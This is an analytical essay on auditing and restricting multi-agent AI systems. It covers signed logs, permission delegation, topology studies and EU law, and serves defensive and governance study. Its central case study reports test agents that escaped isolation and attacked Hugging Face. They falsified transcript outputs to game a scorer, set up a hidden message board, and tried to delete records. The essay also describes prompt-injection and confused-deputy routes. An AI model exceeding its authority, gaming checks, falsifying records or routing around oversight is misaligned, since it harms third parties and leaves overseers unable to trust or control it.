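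In *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) recommend a tamper-evident log for organisations whose agents share an environment. Each organisation would also sign the record of its own agents' actions with a secret key, so that anyone can verify who signed it. They note that a signature proves only that the signer committed to that account of an action, not that the action happened. An auditor can still use this, since the signer can't later give a different account without contradicting itself. Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources commissioned the report, which bases its recommendations on published research and conversations with companies and doesn't test them.

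### Whose permission covers the writer's act?

Attributing an action to "the writer" may not identify which agent took it, because a run can contain twenty writers that all started from the same instructions. Reid and colleagues recommend giving each running agent, rather than each type of agent or model, its own identifier and a named owner. If all twenty writers log in to a database with the same password, the database's records will show a single user.

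An auditor who has identified the agent must still check whether it had permission. Suppose a manager, Maria, may read the accounts, edit a report and send it to customers. She allows the planner to read the accounts and edit the report. The planner allows the researcher only to read the accounts. The researcher then calls the writer and asks it to change a figure in the report. The writer's own login allows edits, so the change goes through.

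If the system checks only the writer's login, any agent that can reach the writer can edit the report through it, whatever Maria and the planner decided. Security engineers call such a writer a confused deputy, because it uses its own permissions on behalf of somebody who lacks them. The problem is older than AI agents, but Reid and colleagues consider language models particularly prone to it, because developers generally don't train them to question the authority of whoever gives an instruction.

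A stricter rule is that no agent can pass on more than it holds. The authority behind a request is then whatever every link in the chain has in common:

{read, edit, send} ∩ {read, edit} ∩ {read} = {read}.

Under this rule, nobody's permission covers the edit, and the software should refuse it even though the writer's login would allow it.

However, the strict rule also blocks useful work. A company may build a payments agent so that its other agents don't need access to the bank account. If the planner can't make payments, the strict rule stops it from asking the payments agent to make one. A developer can avoid this by treating "may request an edit" as a separate permission from "may edit". The planner could then let the researcher request corrections to figures but not to anything else. When any agent may call any other, every call has to carry its permissions, since nobody knows beforehand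 which agents will form the chain.

Each delegation should leave a signed statement of who gave which permission to whom, when the permission expires, and which earlier delegation authorized it. An auditor can then follow the statements from the writer's edit back to Maria, or to the point where the chain breaks.

Agents may also act on outdated permissions. In a hypothetical case from Reid and colleagues, a company mistakenly authorises a purchasing agent to spend $20,000 instead of $10,000. The company notices the error and lowers the limit during several days of negotiation, but the agent checked its limit only at the start, so it closes a deal above the new limit. An auditor who saw only the original permission would consider the deal authorised. Reid and colleagues recommend rechecking permissions at every sensitive action.

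An unbroken chain shows that the agents had permission, but not that Maria wanted what they did with it. If she gave the planner broad rights and told it to "sort out the report", a disastrous edit might be fully authorised. The auditor would then have to ask why she gave the planner those rights.

### Twelve hundred agents that should have been alone

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing on cybersecurity tasks escaped their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI let three outside researchers investigate the agents' behavior. They were Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR, which evaluates AI models, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), is unusually good evidence about agents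 that call one another freely and work at the same time.

OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents from one another, so the permitted graph had no links. But about 1,200 agents exchanged over 70,000 messages and files on an unsanctioned message board, and about 700 of them joined the attack. An auditor who relied on the system's design would have concluded there were no calls to trace.

The investigators worked mainly from two records, both supplied by OpenAI. One was a copy of the board with about 1.2 million entries, most of them fragments of files. The other was a set of about 1,300 transcripts, each showing one agent's actions and the reasoning its model wrote before acting. The investigators couldn't search OpenAI's systems themselves, but they could ask for more data, and OpenAI provided more several times. They spent six days at OpenAI over three visits.

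The investigators' first set of transcripts covered only a small part of the relevant activity. OpenAI had selected about 285 transcripts by searching for signs of the intrusion. On the second visit, the investigators drew 100 random messages from the board and found that 15 concerned the attack, but they could trace only three of the 15 to an agent in their set. OpenAI repeated the test with about 300 messages about the attack and traced a quarter of them, which suggested that the set held roughly 30% of the relevant activity.

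OpenAI then supplied 1,196 transcripts, some of which the investigators already had, chosen by a simple search for agents that had used the board. In a new random sample of 100 messages, the investigators traced 93 to the exact action that wrote them and six more to a probable author. Wijk and colleagues conclude that the agents in their set produced well over 95% of the board's activity. The sample alone supports a slightly weaker claim, since one miss in 100 is compatible with a true share of about 94.5%. The transcripts contain less of the activity, a bit over 90% by the investigators' estimate, because some end early and others have gaps where an agent's environment was reset.

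This completeness test takes little effort, and other auditors could copy it. But it starts from messages on the board, so it can't reveal an agent that took part without writing there. The investigators found agents that communicated elsewhere, though they believe such communication was a small minority of the traffic.

Some evidence had also disappeared before the investigators arrived. Agents had used an earlier board in June, but on July 6 OpenAI replaced the shared software store that hosted it, which by OpenAI's account erased the messages. Replacing the store was a reasonable repair, but the investigators saw only one transcript from before July 6.

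### Records that the agents had altered

At least 96 of the transcripts, about 7%, contain results that agents falsified. In one, an agent ran a command that should have printed "REAL", but the transcript shows "SPOOFTEST". All the cases the investigators found were small, obvious tests like this one. A hash chain wouldn't have exposed them, because the results were already false when they were recorded.

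The agents were trying to deceive an automated scorer that they believed would check their transcripts for cheating, although OpenAI's scorer didn't read transcripts. The investigators found little sign that the agents were trying to hide anything from people, but an altered record also misleads human readers.

The investigators did not learn that the falsification had worked until their third visit. Before the second, they had offered to finish with the smaller set of transcripts as long as the report described the gaps in that set. OpenAI accepted, and only later collected a fuller set and invited them back. Without the third visit, the report would probably have missed one of its most important findings for anyone who relies on such records.

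The investigators can't rule out that they missed subtler falsifications. They think it unlikely, because they would expect to see some attempts that were better than the crude tests but short of a perfect forgery. The copy of the board has a similar weakness. OpenAI made it on July 20, and by July 19 agents had gained administrator rights on the machines that hosted the board. The investigators saw agents try to delete messages, but never saw one succeed.

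Even where the records were truthful, the investigators had to work out missing details. The transcripts had no times for individual actions, so the investigators estimated them from moments when an agent happened to see the time, and checked the method against 20 exact times from OpenAI. The agents had also chosen their own names, and the investigators at first mistook one of them, "PHASEONE", for a stage of a project. An identifier assigned by the software that started each agent would have prevented that mistake.

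### Who reads 1,300 transcripts?

Many of the transcripts were millions of tokens long. If each were one million tokens long, a person reading 250 words a minute would need about 50 hours per transcript and 65,000 hours for all of them, or more than 30 years of full-time work. The investigators had agents built on GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, do most of the reading, and used roughly $400,000 worth of free access to the model.

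These analysis agents searched every transcript for twelve kinds of behavior, such as attempts to deceive people, and picked out passages for the investigators to check. They made mistakes that went unnoticed for some time. One agent left a large amount of data out of a draft chart, and another reported nonexistent differences between two datasets. The agents produced over a thousand pages of analysis, too much for the investigators to verify in full.

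A bigger concern is that the investigators used GPT-5.6 Sol as the analyst, and the same model made up about 5% of the agents in the attack. They saw no analyst lie, but aren't confident that they would have noticed. They did see the model take the agents' side. In one case, an agent had disguised a malicious change to Hugging Face's software as a routine test, and the analyst didn't say clearly that this was deceptive. A second analyst suggested that the first might have overstated the problem, because the other agents on the board had approved the change.

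An auditor could measure this weakness by adding transcripts with known faults to the set. If the analysts found 40 of 50 planted falsifications, and the planted ones were as hard to find as the real ones, the 96 real ones found would imply a total of about 120. Repeating the reading with another company's model would also help, but the audited company would have to let the transcripts leave the company.

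### What the agents were after

Wijk and colleagues conclude that the agents were mainly trying to learn how their test's scorer worked, so that they could trick it. Early accounts, including a July report in Fortune (2026), said they were searching Hugging Face's datasets for answers to the test.

Part of the evidence comes from 100 agents that joined the attack during the busiest hour for joining. An analysis agent tagged the motives in their written reasoning, and each agent could have several. It found an interest in the scorer in 97 transcripts and an interest in solutions or other agents' attempts in 89. When it had to choose a main motive, it chose the scorer for about 60% of the agents and solutions for about 30%. These numbers alone are weak support for the conclusion, because nearly every agent had both motives and the investigators say the two were often hard to separate. The investigators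 also had no time to check the tags carefully.

The agents' behavior is better evidence. Within hours of setting up the board, they could work out the answers the test expected, so stolen answers would have added little. They held back because they thought the scorer would detect how they had obtained the answers. Many had also concluded, often correctly, that their task had no legitimate solution.

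The transcripts give clearer evidence of what the agents knew. Many recognised that the attack was outside their task. One wrote, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." Such doubts rarely changed what the agents did, and none tried to alert a person.

Some agents treated the board as an authority. One that had found a way to send email asked the others whether it could write to a dataset's owner. Another agent objected that this would manipulate a real person, and the first dropped the idea. The outcome was good, but an agent that nobody had put in charge made the decision. A log of delegations would have traced the decision to that agent and not to a person.

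### What the investigation left open

The investigators don't know why a large share of the agents, including all the main coordinators of the attack, stopped at about the same moment on July 12. They couldn't question the internal research model behind about 95% of the attackers, because OpenAI had shut it down and restricted access to it.

OpenAI and the investigators had agreed to leave out other questions, including how the behavior arose in training, how far the intrusion went, whether OpenAI's safeguards were adequate and whether its response was sound, so these questions remained unanswered. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, the day before the two sides agreed on this scope, METR had called for investigations that also look for root causes, which it said could take weeks or months.

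OpenAI also chose the dates and could remove any non-public information from the report. It allowed only 30 direct quotations from the agents' reasoning, so the investigators paraphrased others. They state that OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where they note it in the report. They also acknowledge that not wanting to discourage other companies from inviting investigators affected some of their decisions about wording and redactions.

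A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior* objected that OpenAI got credit for an independent investigation on very restrictive terms. The commenter wanted investigators to have the kind of access that the US National Transportation Safety Board has after a plane crash, by law if necessary. The criticism seems right about scope, because an investigator on these terms could establish what the agents did without ever asking which people let it happen. It seems less convincing about the findings, because the published report contains plenty that embarrasses OpenAI, and OpenAI twice invited the investigators back to fill gaps they had pointed out.

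Evidence on that comes mostly from OpenAI itself. Its technical report shows that the company missed or failed to act on several warning signs before the breach, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). Wijk and colleagues report that heavy traffic from agents caused an outage on July 4, that a security investigation began the next day, and that OpenAI approved new experiments on July 7. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* concludes that safeguards the company uses in its products would have flagged the incident as unsafe. If that is correct, somebody decided to run these tests without them, and an audit of responsibility would need the record of that decision as much as the agents' transcripts.

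### What the law requires

The EU's AI Act (Regulation 2024/1689) contains the most relevant record-keeping duties, but they cover only "high-risk" systems. These include AI used for hiring or credit scoring, and AI that serves as a safety component in certain regulated products. Article 12 requires such systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help identify risks and monitor how the system operates. Articles 19 and 26 require the provider (which develops the system or has it developed) and the deployer (which uses it) to each keep the logs it controls for at least six months.

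These duties don't apply yet. The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that the Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending law that entered into force on July 27, postponed the high-risk rules to December 2, 2027 for the listed uses and to August 2, 2028 for regulated products.

The 2024 text of the EU AI Act has no separate rule for agents that call other agents. It regulates "AI systems", and a group of agents might count as one system or several. Article 12 gives a detailed minimum for what logs must contain only for remote biometric identification, where they must include details such as the times of each use and the people who checked the result. It doesn't explicitly require logs to show which agent called which, what permissions were delegated or the full input to each model, and it doesn't mention hash chains. A company could probably meet the wording with logs from which an auditor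 couldn't reconstruct a run, though regulators might read the general purpose of the logs as requiring more.

Article 25 more directly addresses systems that involve several organisations. It requires the provider of a high-risk system to agree in writing with companies that supply AI systems, tools or components for it on the information and technical access the provider needs to comply. This works for suppliers the provider knows in advance, but is much less useful if an agent finds another company's agent during a run.

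The logging duties would probably not have covered the Hugging Face incident even if they had been in force. The Act largely excludes testing before a system reaches the market, and a cybersecurity test of this kind isn't among the listed high-risk uses.

According to Reid and colleagues, AIUC-1, a voluntary standard for AI agents, requires logging the whole chain of execution.

### Does internal blame matter?

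If one organisation runs every agent, it can simply be held responsible for whatever they do together. A customer who receives a wrong report can complain to the organisation and has no reason to care whether the researcher agent or the checker agent made the mistake.

This approach doesn't depend on finding the decisive step in a failure. Even the best automated methods find that step in no more than about half of hand-labelled failures, and a customer shouldn't have to wait for a better method. The approach also covers harm that results from many actions that were each reasonable. Reid and colleagues recommend assigning accountability to named roles and owners beforehand, so that it doesn't depend on identifying one decisive actor afterwards. A company that is responsible for the whole system also has a reason to keep good records, since it gains nothing from a confusing log.

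The July incident supports this view. One agent took over the work of the board's founder and sent hundreds of assignments to others, and 9 of 30 randomly chosen agents had received work that originated with it. But blaming this agent would do little for Hugging Face. The agent can't pay damages, and removing it alone would have left in place the tests, the shared software store and hundreds of other agents looking for ways to cheat.

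Internal causes still matter for repairs and for fairness to staff. The tasks contributed to the cheating. The benchmark's designers estimate that 30% to 40% of its targets can't be attacked in the required way, which drove agents to look for other routes. Fixing the tasks would remove one reason to cheat, and better isolation would limit what a cheating agent could do. A company that accepts responsibility as a whole without investigating the internal causes may fix neither the tasks nor the isolation, and may blame the engineer on duty for a decision somebody else made weeks earlier.

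When the agents belong to different organisations, deciding which agent was at fault becomes a dispute between companies. Suppose a retailer runs the planner, a data company runs the researcher, and an agency runs the writer and the checker. The retailer may have to compensate its customer for a wrong figure, but it will want to recover the money from whoever was at fault. The data company pays if the responsible agent is the one that made the earliest decisive mistake, while the agency pays if it is the one that missed the last reasonable chance to catch the mistake. The companies can't determine from the logs which rule should apply, so they should agree on one in their contracts, along with the records that each must keep.

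The companies also have to be able to match their records with one another's, which may be impossible even if each logs its own agents perfectly. In the July incident, an extreme case of this problem, Hugging Face had evidence of an intruder and OpenAI had the intruder's transcripts. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) reports that OpenAI discovered it was responsible when it asked Hugging Face to revoke some credentials and learned that Hugging Face had already done so.

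A company may not know that its system includes an agent it doesn't control. Reid and colleagues warn that this happens when a customer sends an agent to use a service built for human customers. A retailer's log may show what looks like an ordinary customer chat, without recording whose software wrote the customer's half.

An auditor may find no owner for an agent on the open internet. Reid and colleagues cite security researchers who examined Moltbook, a social network for AI agents with over 1.5 million registered agents, and found only about 17,000 people behind them. Companies can give their own agents verifiable identities, but nobody can force other agents to carry them. If the retailer's agent makes a deal with an agent that later disappears, a signed log will show what they agreed, but the retailer may have to bear the loss because it is the only party anyone can identify.

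## Should deployed systems be restricted in which agents may call which?

Restricting calls is most useful when developers need to prove something before a system runs, for example that no payment can go through without a person's approval. Performance is a weaker reason to restrict them, because the best arrangement depends on the task, and in the main comparison, teams whose agents all exchanged messages did about as well on average as teams with an orchestrator. Budgets, permissions and logs provide several of the benefits people expect from restricted calls, and they work in any arrangement.

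### Who recommends what

Erik Schluntz and Barry Zhang of Anthropic made an influential case for simplicity in *Building effective agents* (December 2024). After a year of work with dozens of teams, Anthropic concluded that the most successful ones used "simple, composable patterns" instead of complex frameworks. This advice rests on experience with customers, not on a controlled comparison. The article distinguishes workflows, in which developers connect several models in a predefined pattern, from agents, which direct their own processes and use of tools. Willison praised it for defining these terms.

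Anthropic has since given more attention to multi-agent designs, which its later guide, *Building Effective AI Agents*, covers alongside single agents. In June 2025 the company also described a research system in which a lead agent directs subagents, and reported that it outperformed a single agent by 90.2% on an internal test. But Anthropic also reported that multi-agent systems used about 15 times as many tokens as chats, while single agents used about four times as many, so some of the gain may come from using more tokens.

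*Don't Build Multi-Agents* (Yan, 2025), from Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, recommends stricter limits. It advises starting with one agent that does everything in sequence, and ruling out by default any design that breaks either of two principles. The first is that agents should share their full traces, and the second is that actions carry implicit decisions, which can conflict. Yan gives the example of two subagents building a clone of the game Flappy Bird. One builds a background that looks like Super Mario Bros., and the other builds a bird that doesn't match it. Sending both the full task doesn't solve the problem, because each still makes choices about style that the other can't see.

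Ten months later, *Multi-Agents* (Yan, 2026) described designs that Cognition now uses, in which several agents contribute ideas but only one writes. A second agent reviews the code that Devin writes and finds an average of two bugs per proposed change, about 58% of them severe. The review works best when the reviewer has not seen the writer's conversation, which goes against the 2025 principle of sharing everything. Devin can also act as a manager that splits a large task among child agents. Yan still calls arbitrary networks of negotiating agents "mostly a distraction".

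The figures come from the company that sells Devin, and they don't show how many bugs a longer check by the first agent would have found. Yan's rule allows only one agent to change the code, but it doesn't restrict which agents may call one another.

At the other end, Yang and colleagues want general-purpose agents to divide the work among themselves, as a human team does when a task changes. They argue that fixed roles and routes suit only particular domains and limit how agents can cooperate. They hope to make this collaboration reliable by repairing failures during the run, but their repairs have so far left many large errors, even on artificial tasks.

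*AMAS* and the 2025 position paper on topology favour a middle option, in which software chooses a graph for each task. In *AMAS*, Leong and colleagues object to using one hand-designed graph for every input, because different inputs need different paths through the agents. They report that AMAS beats leading single-agent and multi-agent systems on question answering, maths and code generation, with several underlying models. That supports choosing a graph over fixing one, at least for such tasks, but it isn't evidence for letting agents choose each call, because AMAS settles the graph before the agents start.

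### A comparison of five arrangements

In *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) tried to isolate the effect of how agents are arranged. In a version revised in 2026, they tested a single agent and four kinds of team on six sets of tasks, with the same prompts and tools. They used nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, the newest being GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5. One model was no longer available for two of the task sets, which left 260 combinations of model, arrangement and task set.

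In the independent teams, agents worked separately, and software joined their answers without comparing them. In the centralized teams, an orchestrator assigned the work and checked the results. In the decentralized teams, every agent exchanged messages with every other in rounds of debate. The hybrid teams had an orchestrator, and workers also exchanged some messages directly.

The table shows average success rates for five of the task sets:

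| Tasks | Single agent | Independent | Centralized | Decentralized |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 35% | 55% | 63% | 61% |
| Office work | 63% | 56% | 62% | 66% |
| Web research | 32% | 21% | 32% | 35% |
| Crafting objects in Minecraft | 57% | 17% | 28% | 33% |
| Fixing software bugs | 52% | 44% | 51% | 49% |

The financial questions are easy to split among agents, since one can read regulatory news while another searches company filings and a third looks at operations. Crafting an object takes a few steps in a fixed order, so a single agent can look up the recipe, move the ingredients and finish in three turns. A centralized team assigned the recipe to one agent and the inventory to another, although the recipe took a single lookup and every agent could already see the inventory. Centralized teams also did worse than a single agent on the sixth set, which consisted of command-line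 tasks, at 28% compared with 34%.

These results give little reason to stop workers from talking to one another. Kim and colleagues report that decentralized teams averaged 47.7% overall, centralized teams 46.3% and single agents 46.6%. Independent teams, whose agents could not communicate, did worst at 37.0%. Small differences may be due to chance, especially on the bug-fixing and command-line tasks, where each combination had only 20 tasks and success rates were uncertain by about 20 points either way.

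An orchestrator seemed to prevent some mistakes. Kim and colleagues put the rate of coordination failures, such as misread messages and conflicting assignments, at 1.8% for centralized teams and 3.2% for decentralized ones. Hybrid teams, which combine an orchestrator with direct messages between workers, did worse than either, at 12.4%.

None of the teams had agents that could call one another freely. The decentralized agents could all communicate, but only in set rounds, and they could not choose whom to call or start new agents. The main tests used at most four agents.

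### Was the computing cost equal?

Kim and colleagues gave single agents and teams the same total number of reasoning tokens, an average of 4,800 per attempt. A single agent took about 7 turns and a centralized team about 28, so the single agent had roughly 670 tokens per turn and the team 170. On a task that can't be divided among agents, the team uses many of its tokens on messages, which may explain part of its poor result in Minecraft.

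However, the token budgets may not have been fully equal. Kim and colleagues also report that centralized teams had about a third as many successes per 1,000 tokens as single agents, with almost the same success rate, so the teams must have used more tokens. Kim and colleagues probably matched only part of what the agents read and wrote, in which case the teams used more computation and their average scores are less impressive. The study is still the best comparison at roughly equal computation, because many earlier ones also changed the prompts or tools.

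The study is better evidence for matching the arrangement to the task than for any general rule. A formula fitted to the results picked the best arrangement for 87% of the combinations that Kim and colleagues had held back, against 20% for a random choice. But the formula uses the success rate of a single agent, so a developer has to measure that first. It also predicts actual success rates poorly, explaining 37% of the variation between combinations. Measures of how the agents communicated added very little to this, since a simpler version with only the model's capability, the number of tools and the number of agents explains 36%.

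Kim and colleagues call it a particularly robust finding that extra agents stop helping once a single agent succeeds on more than about 45% of tasks, but the statistical support is weaker than they suggest. Their strictest test still shows that teams do better on tasks where a single agent does well, which is unsurprising, but the term for the benefit of extra agents shrinking on such tasks does not survive. The threshold did match the results in 15 of 16 checks on the two newest task sets, so it may be a useful rule of thumb. On the office tasks, however, decentralized teams improved on a single agent that already succeeded 63% of the time.

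### Errors multiplied by seventeen

According to Kim and colleagues, independent teams amplify errors 17.2 times, decentralized teams 7.8 times, hybrid teams 5.1 times and centralized teams 4.4 times. These figures are weaker evidence for using an orchestrator than they seem, because they don't compare how often the systems failed. Single agents failed on about 53% of tasks, so even a team that failed every time would have failed only 1.9 times as often.

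The large figures instead estimate how much extra work coordination failures caused, based on the tokens in the traces. Kim and colleagues report that teams failed at about 1.1 to 1.3 times the rate of single agents. Their average success rates imply a ratio of 1.18 for independent teams, 1.01 for centralized teams and 0.98 for decentralized teams. The estimate from the traces also didn't significantly predict success once the researchers accounted for other measures.

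*Biological Motifs for Agentic Control* (2026) derives a limit on how much more often an independent team can fail than a single agent. If each of n agents fails with probability p, and one failure is enough to spoil the result, the team fails with probability at most np, so four agents can fail at most four times as often as one. The paper checks its theory against the figures of 17.2 and 4.4, but this is a weak check because the theory concerns failed tasks and those figures measure extra work.

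Other research on how errors spread doesn't consistently favor an orchestrator. *From Spark to Fire* (2026) models the early spread of an error with the equation

s(t + 1) ≈ ((1 − δ)I + βA) s(t),

where s(t) lists how strongly the error affects each agent at step t, and A records who is linked to whom. β measures how readily an agent picks up the error from a neighbor, δ measures how readily it drops the error, and I is the identity matrix, which leaves a list unchanged. The error grows at first if βρ(A) > δ. Here ρ(A), the spectral radius, measures how strongly the links feed an error back into the group.

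For four agents that are all linked in both directions, ρ(A) is 3. For an orchestrator with three workers, it is √3. If β is 0.2 and δ is 0.5, an error grows in the fully linked group, where βρ(A) is 0.6 and exceeds δ, but dies out in the orchestrator system, where βρ(A) is about 0.35. In a one-way pipeline, ρ(A) is 0 because nothing an agent sends can come back to it, although an error can still reach the last agent.

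In some experiments, errors spread quickly in groups that were highly connected or had a central hub, and more slowly in decentralized groups. An orchestrator that accepts a wrong figure can send it to every worker. Other studies, summarized in *Decomposition Buys Integrity, Not Yield* (2026), found that hierarchies resist faulty agents better than flat discussions do, and that moderately sparse communication works best. These findings are compatible if a hub's effect depends on how well it checks what it receives.

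*Decomposition Buys Integrity, Not Yield* also points out that adding workers to a tree doesn't provide a second opinion, because the workers usually have different subtasks. If three workers each independently get their part right 90% of the time, all three parts are right only 73% of the time.

### What a fixed graph lets a developer prove

One clear advantage of a finite permitted graph is that software can check every path through it before anyone runs the system. *Agentproof* (Xavier, Jolly and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool for this. The tool converts a workflow defined in one of four agent frameworks into a graph of steps, each with a type such as a model request, a tool or a person's decision.

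Suppose the researcher can buy market data, and company policy requires a person to approve every payment. The intended path is

planner → researcher → person → payment.

Later, a developer adds a direct link from the researcher to the payment step for renewing subscriptions. Agentproof finds such shortcuts by deleting every step where a person decides, then following the remaining links from the start. If it can still reach the payment step, it reports the path, which here is planner → researcher → payment.

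A tool can check whether every path to a payment includes an approval by deleting the approval steps from the graph and searching for a path that still reaches the payment. Deleting those steps would leave any path that avoided every approval intact, so if the search finds nothing, no such path exists. The number of operations grows in proportion to the number of steps and links, so the check is fast. Agentproof took about a tenth of a second to run its structural checks on a graph with 5,000 steps.

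Agentproof also checks for steps that lead nowhere and for cycles with no way out. Xavier and colleagues tried it on 18 workflows they had written themselves, with at most a dozen or so steps each. They designed some to include typical faults, and the tool found all the structural faults, which were in five workflows. Another check found that ten workflows had no approval step, although some may not have needed one. The results show that the tool can detect known kinds of fault, but not how common those faults are in practice.

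The proof also depends on the extracted graph being correct. For the LangGraph framework, Agentproof identifies steps done by a person by looking for "human" in the step's name, so it can miss an approval step called "manager_review" and might mistake a model's step called "humanize_text" for a human approval.

Developers also need to choose the right check. The simplest one looks only for a person's step anywhere in the graph, which doesn't show whether a person approves payments. Agentproof can also check rules about order, and one of its examples requires an approval after the deployment of new software. But as Xavier and colleagues define such rules, a system breaks this one only if it deploys a second time before any approval, so a single deployment that nobody ever approves would pass. The search for unapproved paths doesn't have this gap.

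Even the right check doesn't verify the content of the messages or what the person decided. It tests only that a person's approval step comes before the payment. It would still pass if the researcher misread a price of $1,200 as $12,000 and the person approved the wrong amount, if another agent changed the bank account after the approval, or if a wiring mistake sent rejected payments on to the payment tool. Xavier and colleagues exclude the content of model outputs from their claims.

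If any agent may call any other, the check fails because some path to the payment avoids the person. The payment tool itself could require a signed approval for the exact amount and account. This would protect payments whichever agent made the request, including agents created during the run, and would prevent the change of account that the graph check misses. A fixed graph is more useful for rules that no single tool can enforce, such as requiring a lawyer to see any text before it leaves the company by email, chat or web page.

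Developers could also let the graph change and repeat the check after each change. Xavier and colleagues recommend this for systems that add agents or links while they run. At 50 steps, the structural checks take about 0.04 milliseconds, so speed wouldn't be a problem. The software could refuse only new links that open an unapproved path to a payment, and let the agents choose the rest.

### Four reasons to restrict calls

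Developers can't test every route through a free topology, but they can still estimate how often the system fails. Ten messages among four agents can follow 59,049 routes, compared with 243 when every message goes to or from an orchestrator. If the system fails in 1% of runs, the chance of 300 test runs without a failure is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. Three hundred clean runs are therefore good evidence that the failure rate is below 1%, however many routes there are.

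This reply holds only if real use resembles the tests. An attacker who can plant instructions on a web page will look for the rare route that works, and a new model version can invalidate old test results. Removing a dangerous route helps in both cases. The argument for restricting calls is therefore strongest for systems that read material from strangers and can do serious damage.

A second reason for restricting who calls whom is that nobody can be sure agents that call one another freely will stop. This justifies a shared budget, but not such a restriction, because the budget stops the calls in any arrangement. Banning cycles wouldn't guarantee that the agents stop, since a single agent can repeat the same tool request indefinitely.

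Preventing agents from misusing each other's permissions is harder. Suppose the researcher reads a web page with a hidden instruction to change the bank details on an invoice, and only the writer can edit invoices. If any agent may call any other, the researcher can ask the writer directly to make the change. If only the planner may call the writer, the researcher can still include the request in its reply to the planner, which may pass it on. The restriction helps because the planner might catch the malicious request, but it doesn't guarantee that the request will be stopped.

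The usual reply is that each call should carry its permissions, so that an agent can't pass on more than it has. This works well for the direct call, which the software refuses because the researcher has no right to edit invoices. It works less well when the request goes through the planner, which does have that right. The planner's call to the writer looks properly authorized, even though the idea came from the web page. Restricting calls can therefore hide where a request started. To prevent this, the software would have to track untrusted text and limit what an agent may do after reading it, whether the call is direct or goes through the planner.

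Finally, restriction might make failures easier to trace, but there is little evidence for this. Even when agents act one at a time, the best automated methods miss the decisive step in at least half of hand-labelled failures. Their accuracy improves considerably when they have a record of every model's full input, so keeping good records may matter more than simplifying the call graph.

But nobody has measured how well these methods work when agents call one another freely and at the same time. A fixed sequence of calls also lets a developer compare a corrected run with the original step by step. A company that must explain every failure to its customers therefore has a reason to prefer a fixed call graph until better evidence exists.

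### When agents use a shared folder instead

Banning calls between two agents doesn't stop them from communicating if they share anything else, such as a folder where a research agent can leave notes for a writing agent. The list of calls wouldn't include this contact.

In July 2026, OpenAI's test agents set up an unsanctioned message board although the design gave them no links to one another. A ban that agents can get around may be worse for an auditor than no ban, because it can move messages from a channel that the developers record to one that they don't.

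Agents that share files or network access can get around restrictions on which agents they may call, which is a reason to enforce the restrictions properly rather than give them up. Most agents have no particular reason to look for a way around them, so even a loosely enforced list of permitted calls probably prevents most unwanted ones. To establish that contact was impossible, however, each agent needs its own files and network access, and the developers' software has to copy specific files from one agent to another. Agents then can't work in the same folder, which is often the simplest way to write code or a report together.

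### Options between a pipeline and a free topology

Developers can combine several partial restrictions. The table assumes that ordinary code enforces each of them and that agents have no way around it.

| Restriction | What it rules out | What it leaves open | What it costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| No cycles in the permitted graph | Work returning to an agent that already had it | Endless repetition inside one agent | A draft can't go back for revision unless developers add a separate step for each round |
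| Workers cannot call workers | Direct exchanges that the orchestrator doesn't see | Influence through the orchestrator, and loops between it and a worker | More messages, and an orchestrator that can become a bottleneck |
| Depth limit | Chains of calls beyond a set length | Very wide trees, if nothing limits the calls per agent | Tasks that need another layer fail or need a redesign |
| Allowed list of calls | Every call that is not on the list | Cycles within the list, and bad messages over allowed links | Developers have to foresee which agents will need each other |
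| Choice among approved graphs | Patterns that nobody has reviewed | A poor choice of graph, and faults within an approved one | Developers have to test every graph and the software that chooses |
| One logged channel | Messages that leave no record | Any call, loop or harmful message | Storage, privacy risks, and a stop to all messages if the channel fails |
| Shared budget | An unlimited number of calls | Damage within the budget, and one agent using it all up | Some useful work gets cut off |

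Developers can add a logged channel and a shared budget to a system whose agents call one another freely, because neither restricts who may call whom. The other five measures limit the routes calls can take. None of the seven prevents an agent from sending a wrong figure to a permitted recipient.

In the four-agent example, suppose that the researcher, writer and checker may not call each other. Three rounds of revision between the writer and the checker would then take 12 messages through the planner instead of 6 directly, and three drafts of 5,000 tokens each would add 15,000 tokens to the planner's conversation. The benefit is that the planner can notice when the checker first asks for a shorter introduction and then for more background, and can resolve the conflict. The team loses this benefit if the planner only forwards the messages.

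A list of allowed calls could instead contain only five: planner to researcher, researcher to writer, writer to checker, checker to writer, and checker to planner. Only the checker then has a choice, between returning the draft to the writer and reporting to the planner. Ten messages can follow only eight routes. At a minute per route, a developer could read them all in eight minutes, compared with 41 days when the agents can call one another freely.

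The list also stops the checker from calling the researcher directly to find the source of a doubtful cost figure. The checker has to call the planner, which calls the researcher, which calls the writer, which calls the checker. That takes four calls instead of the two needed for a direct question and answer, and the writer may leave out the source. If the developer lets the checker and the researcher call each other, the number of routes rises from 8 to 274. Under either list, the writer and the checker can still send a draft back and forth forever, so the system also needs a budget.

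### What current products restrict

Products have become more permissive since the early arguments for simple designs. In June 2025, according to Yan, Claude Code never ran a subagent in parallel with the main agent, and usually gave the subagent only a question to answer. According to Anthropic's current documentation, Claude Code allows three layers of subagents and 20 running at once by default.

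Other makers' rules on nesting (how many layers of agents can start further agents) vary widely. Codex (as of June 2026) and OpenClaw default to one layer, so a subagent can't start its own subagents, although OpenClaw's users can raise the limit to as many as five. OpenAI's Responses API sets no fixed limit on nesting.

These rules limit who can start an agent, not who can message whom. In Claude Code's experimental agent teams, for example, only the lead can add teammates, but all members can message one another. Devin's child agents are closer to a star, because a child that discovers something useful to the others writes to its manager, which passes the message on. Yan reports that models don't do this by default and that Cognition had to work on it. A restriction on calls can therefore fail unnoticed when an agent with no direct link to another agent never mentions what it found.
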